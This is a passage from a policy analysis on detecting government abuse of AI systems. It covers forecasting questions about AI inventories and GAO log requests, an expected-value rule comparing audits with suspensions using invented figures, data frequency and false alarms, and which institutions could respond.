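| Special cases | "Logs" means prompts, outputs or automatic risk scores. If GAO reports no requests for logs, the question is void | A government shutdown or a change in the law does not move the deadline |

The question on logs is void if GAO never asks, because otherwise a year without any audits would look like good news. The date in the other question allows extra time because the previous inventory was published in April 2026, after OMB's deadline of 22 December 2025.

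The publication question would catch only a crude failure. The answer would still be No for a department that published a list without its most sensitive systems, and that omission is closer to the current problem. Only someone who knew what the list left out could answer a question about completeness, which is another reason to give auditors access.

Neither question is directly about backsliding. A Yes would show that an agency was hiding something, but someone would still have to estimate how likely it was that the hidden activity was abuse.

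### When a warning justifies a response

A warning doesn't have to be probable to be worth acting on. The rule is to respond if

probability × harm × share of the harm that the response prevents > cost of the response

The probability here is the chance that the harm happens if nobody responds. Suppose investigators suspect that a police agency is using an AI system against the president's critics. They put the chance at 5% and the harm at $10 billion. The figures in this example are invented.

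| | Audit of the system | Six-month suspension of the system |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $2 million | $400 million |
| Share of harm prevented | 1% | 30% |
| Expected benefit at a 5% probability | $5 million | $150 million |
| Worth doing at 5%? | Yes | No |
| Lowest probability that justifies it | 2% | 13% |

The audit is worth doing even though the suspicion is probably wrong. The suspension would prevent far more harm than the audit if the suspicion were right, but the chance of that is only 5%, so its drawbacks outweigh the harm it is expected to prevent.

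The audit's 1% is deliberately low, because audits do not always change much. GAO reviewed the AI inventories of 23 civilian agencies and made 35 recommendations, including that 15 agencies correct their inventories. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford's findings suggest that compliance is still poor at Homeland Security.

However, the 1% figure leaves out the audit's main benefit, which is information that helps decide whether to suspend. Suppose an audit finds evidence of abuse 60% of the time when abuse is happening and 5% of the time when it isn't. Finding such evidence would raise the probability of abuse from 5% to 39%, which easily justifies the suspension. A clean audit would lower it to about 2%.

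The thresholds depend on the estimates used to calculate them. If the harm were $5 billion, both would double, to 4% and 27%. Bright Line Watch's experts have also tended to overstate risks. If a forecast of 20% should be 10%, it falls below the original threshold for the suspension, but the audit is still justified. Mistakes in the forecast therefore matter much less for cheap responses.

### Yearly and monthly data

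Late data make responses less effective. Suppose the suspension prevents 30% of the harm if it starts within a month but only 10% if it starts a year later. With that delay, the lowest probability that justifies suspension rises from 13% to 40%, so a government that waits for yearly data might need to be three times as sure before acting.

Yearly data can be that late. If the inventories keep their current timetable, a system an agency started using in January 2026 will first appear in spring 2027. That delay is tolerable in a slow decline like Hungary's but not in a fast one like Benin's.

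Monthly data on military AI should already exist inside the government. Hegseth's January memo requires monthly progress reports on the department's main AI projects and orders officials to develop measures of how much people use the systems. Congress could ask for copies, with the sensitive parts in a classified annex. Forethought thinks reporting requirements like this could realistically go in the yearly defence and intelligence bills, which Congress has to pass anyway.

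More frequent checks also produce more false alarms. Suppose each of the seven indicators has a 2% chance of a false alarm at each check, and the errors are independent. The chance of at least one false alarm during a year is then 13% with annual checks and 82% with monthly checks. A monthly system would need a stricter cut-off, or a rule that an indicator must stay high for two or three months before anyone raises the alarm publicly.

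### Who could respond, and the cost of false alarms

Congress has the most ways to respond. It can hold hearings, order audits, write rules for AI contracts and pay for better AI of its own. Forethought expected that a Congress controlled by the other party would have more reason to use these powers, and the president's party has since lost the November 2026 midterms. Inspectors general would normally be the quickest to investigate, but Trump has dismissed many of them.

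Unlike auditors, courts can order a government to stop, but only after someone with standing sues. Anthropic had a public ban to challenge and the money to challenge it, and Lin's summary judgment still came nearly six months after the lawsuit. A person who lost a grant because of an AI system's secret instructions might never learn that there was anything to challenge.

Companies can refuse to supply a system, although other suppliers may take their place. Forethought suggests that AI researchers at several companies individually pledge not to work on certain uses, which would make a company that refuses harder to replace. Journalists and civil society groups can file freedom of information requests and report what they find or what agencies withhold.

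All of these people will stop listening if too many warnings turn out to be wrong. In the example above, suppose that after several false alarms only half the officials who need to cooperate with a suspension do so, and the suspension prevents 15% of the harm rather than 30%. The probability needed to justify it then doubles to 27%. Each false alarm therefore wastes a response and makes the next real warning less useful.

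Responses with few downsides, such as audits, are the most exposed to this problem. If auditors investigate whenever there is a 2% chance of abuse, as the rule recommends, about 49 out of 50 audits will find none. That would look like a terrible record if each audit began with a public accusation. GAO could instead audit AI in policing and intelligence on a fixed schedule, whoever is president, and save public warnings for cases where the evidence would justify a drastic response. A routine audit that finds nothing is much less likely to erode trust, and an administration would find it harder to dismiss as a partisan attack.
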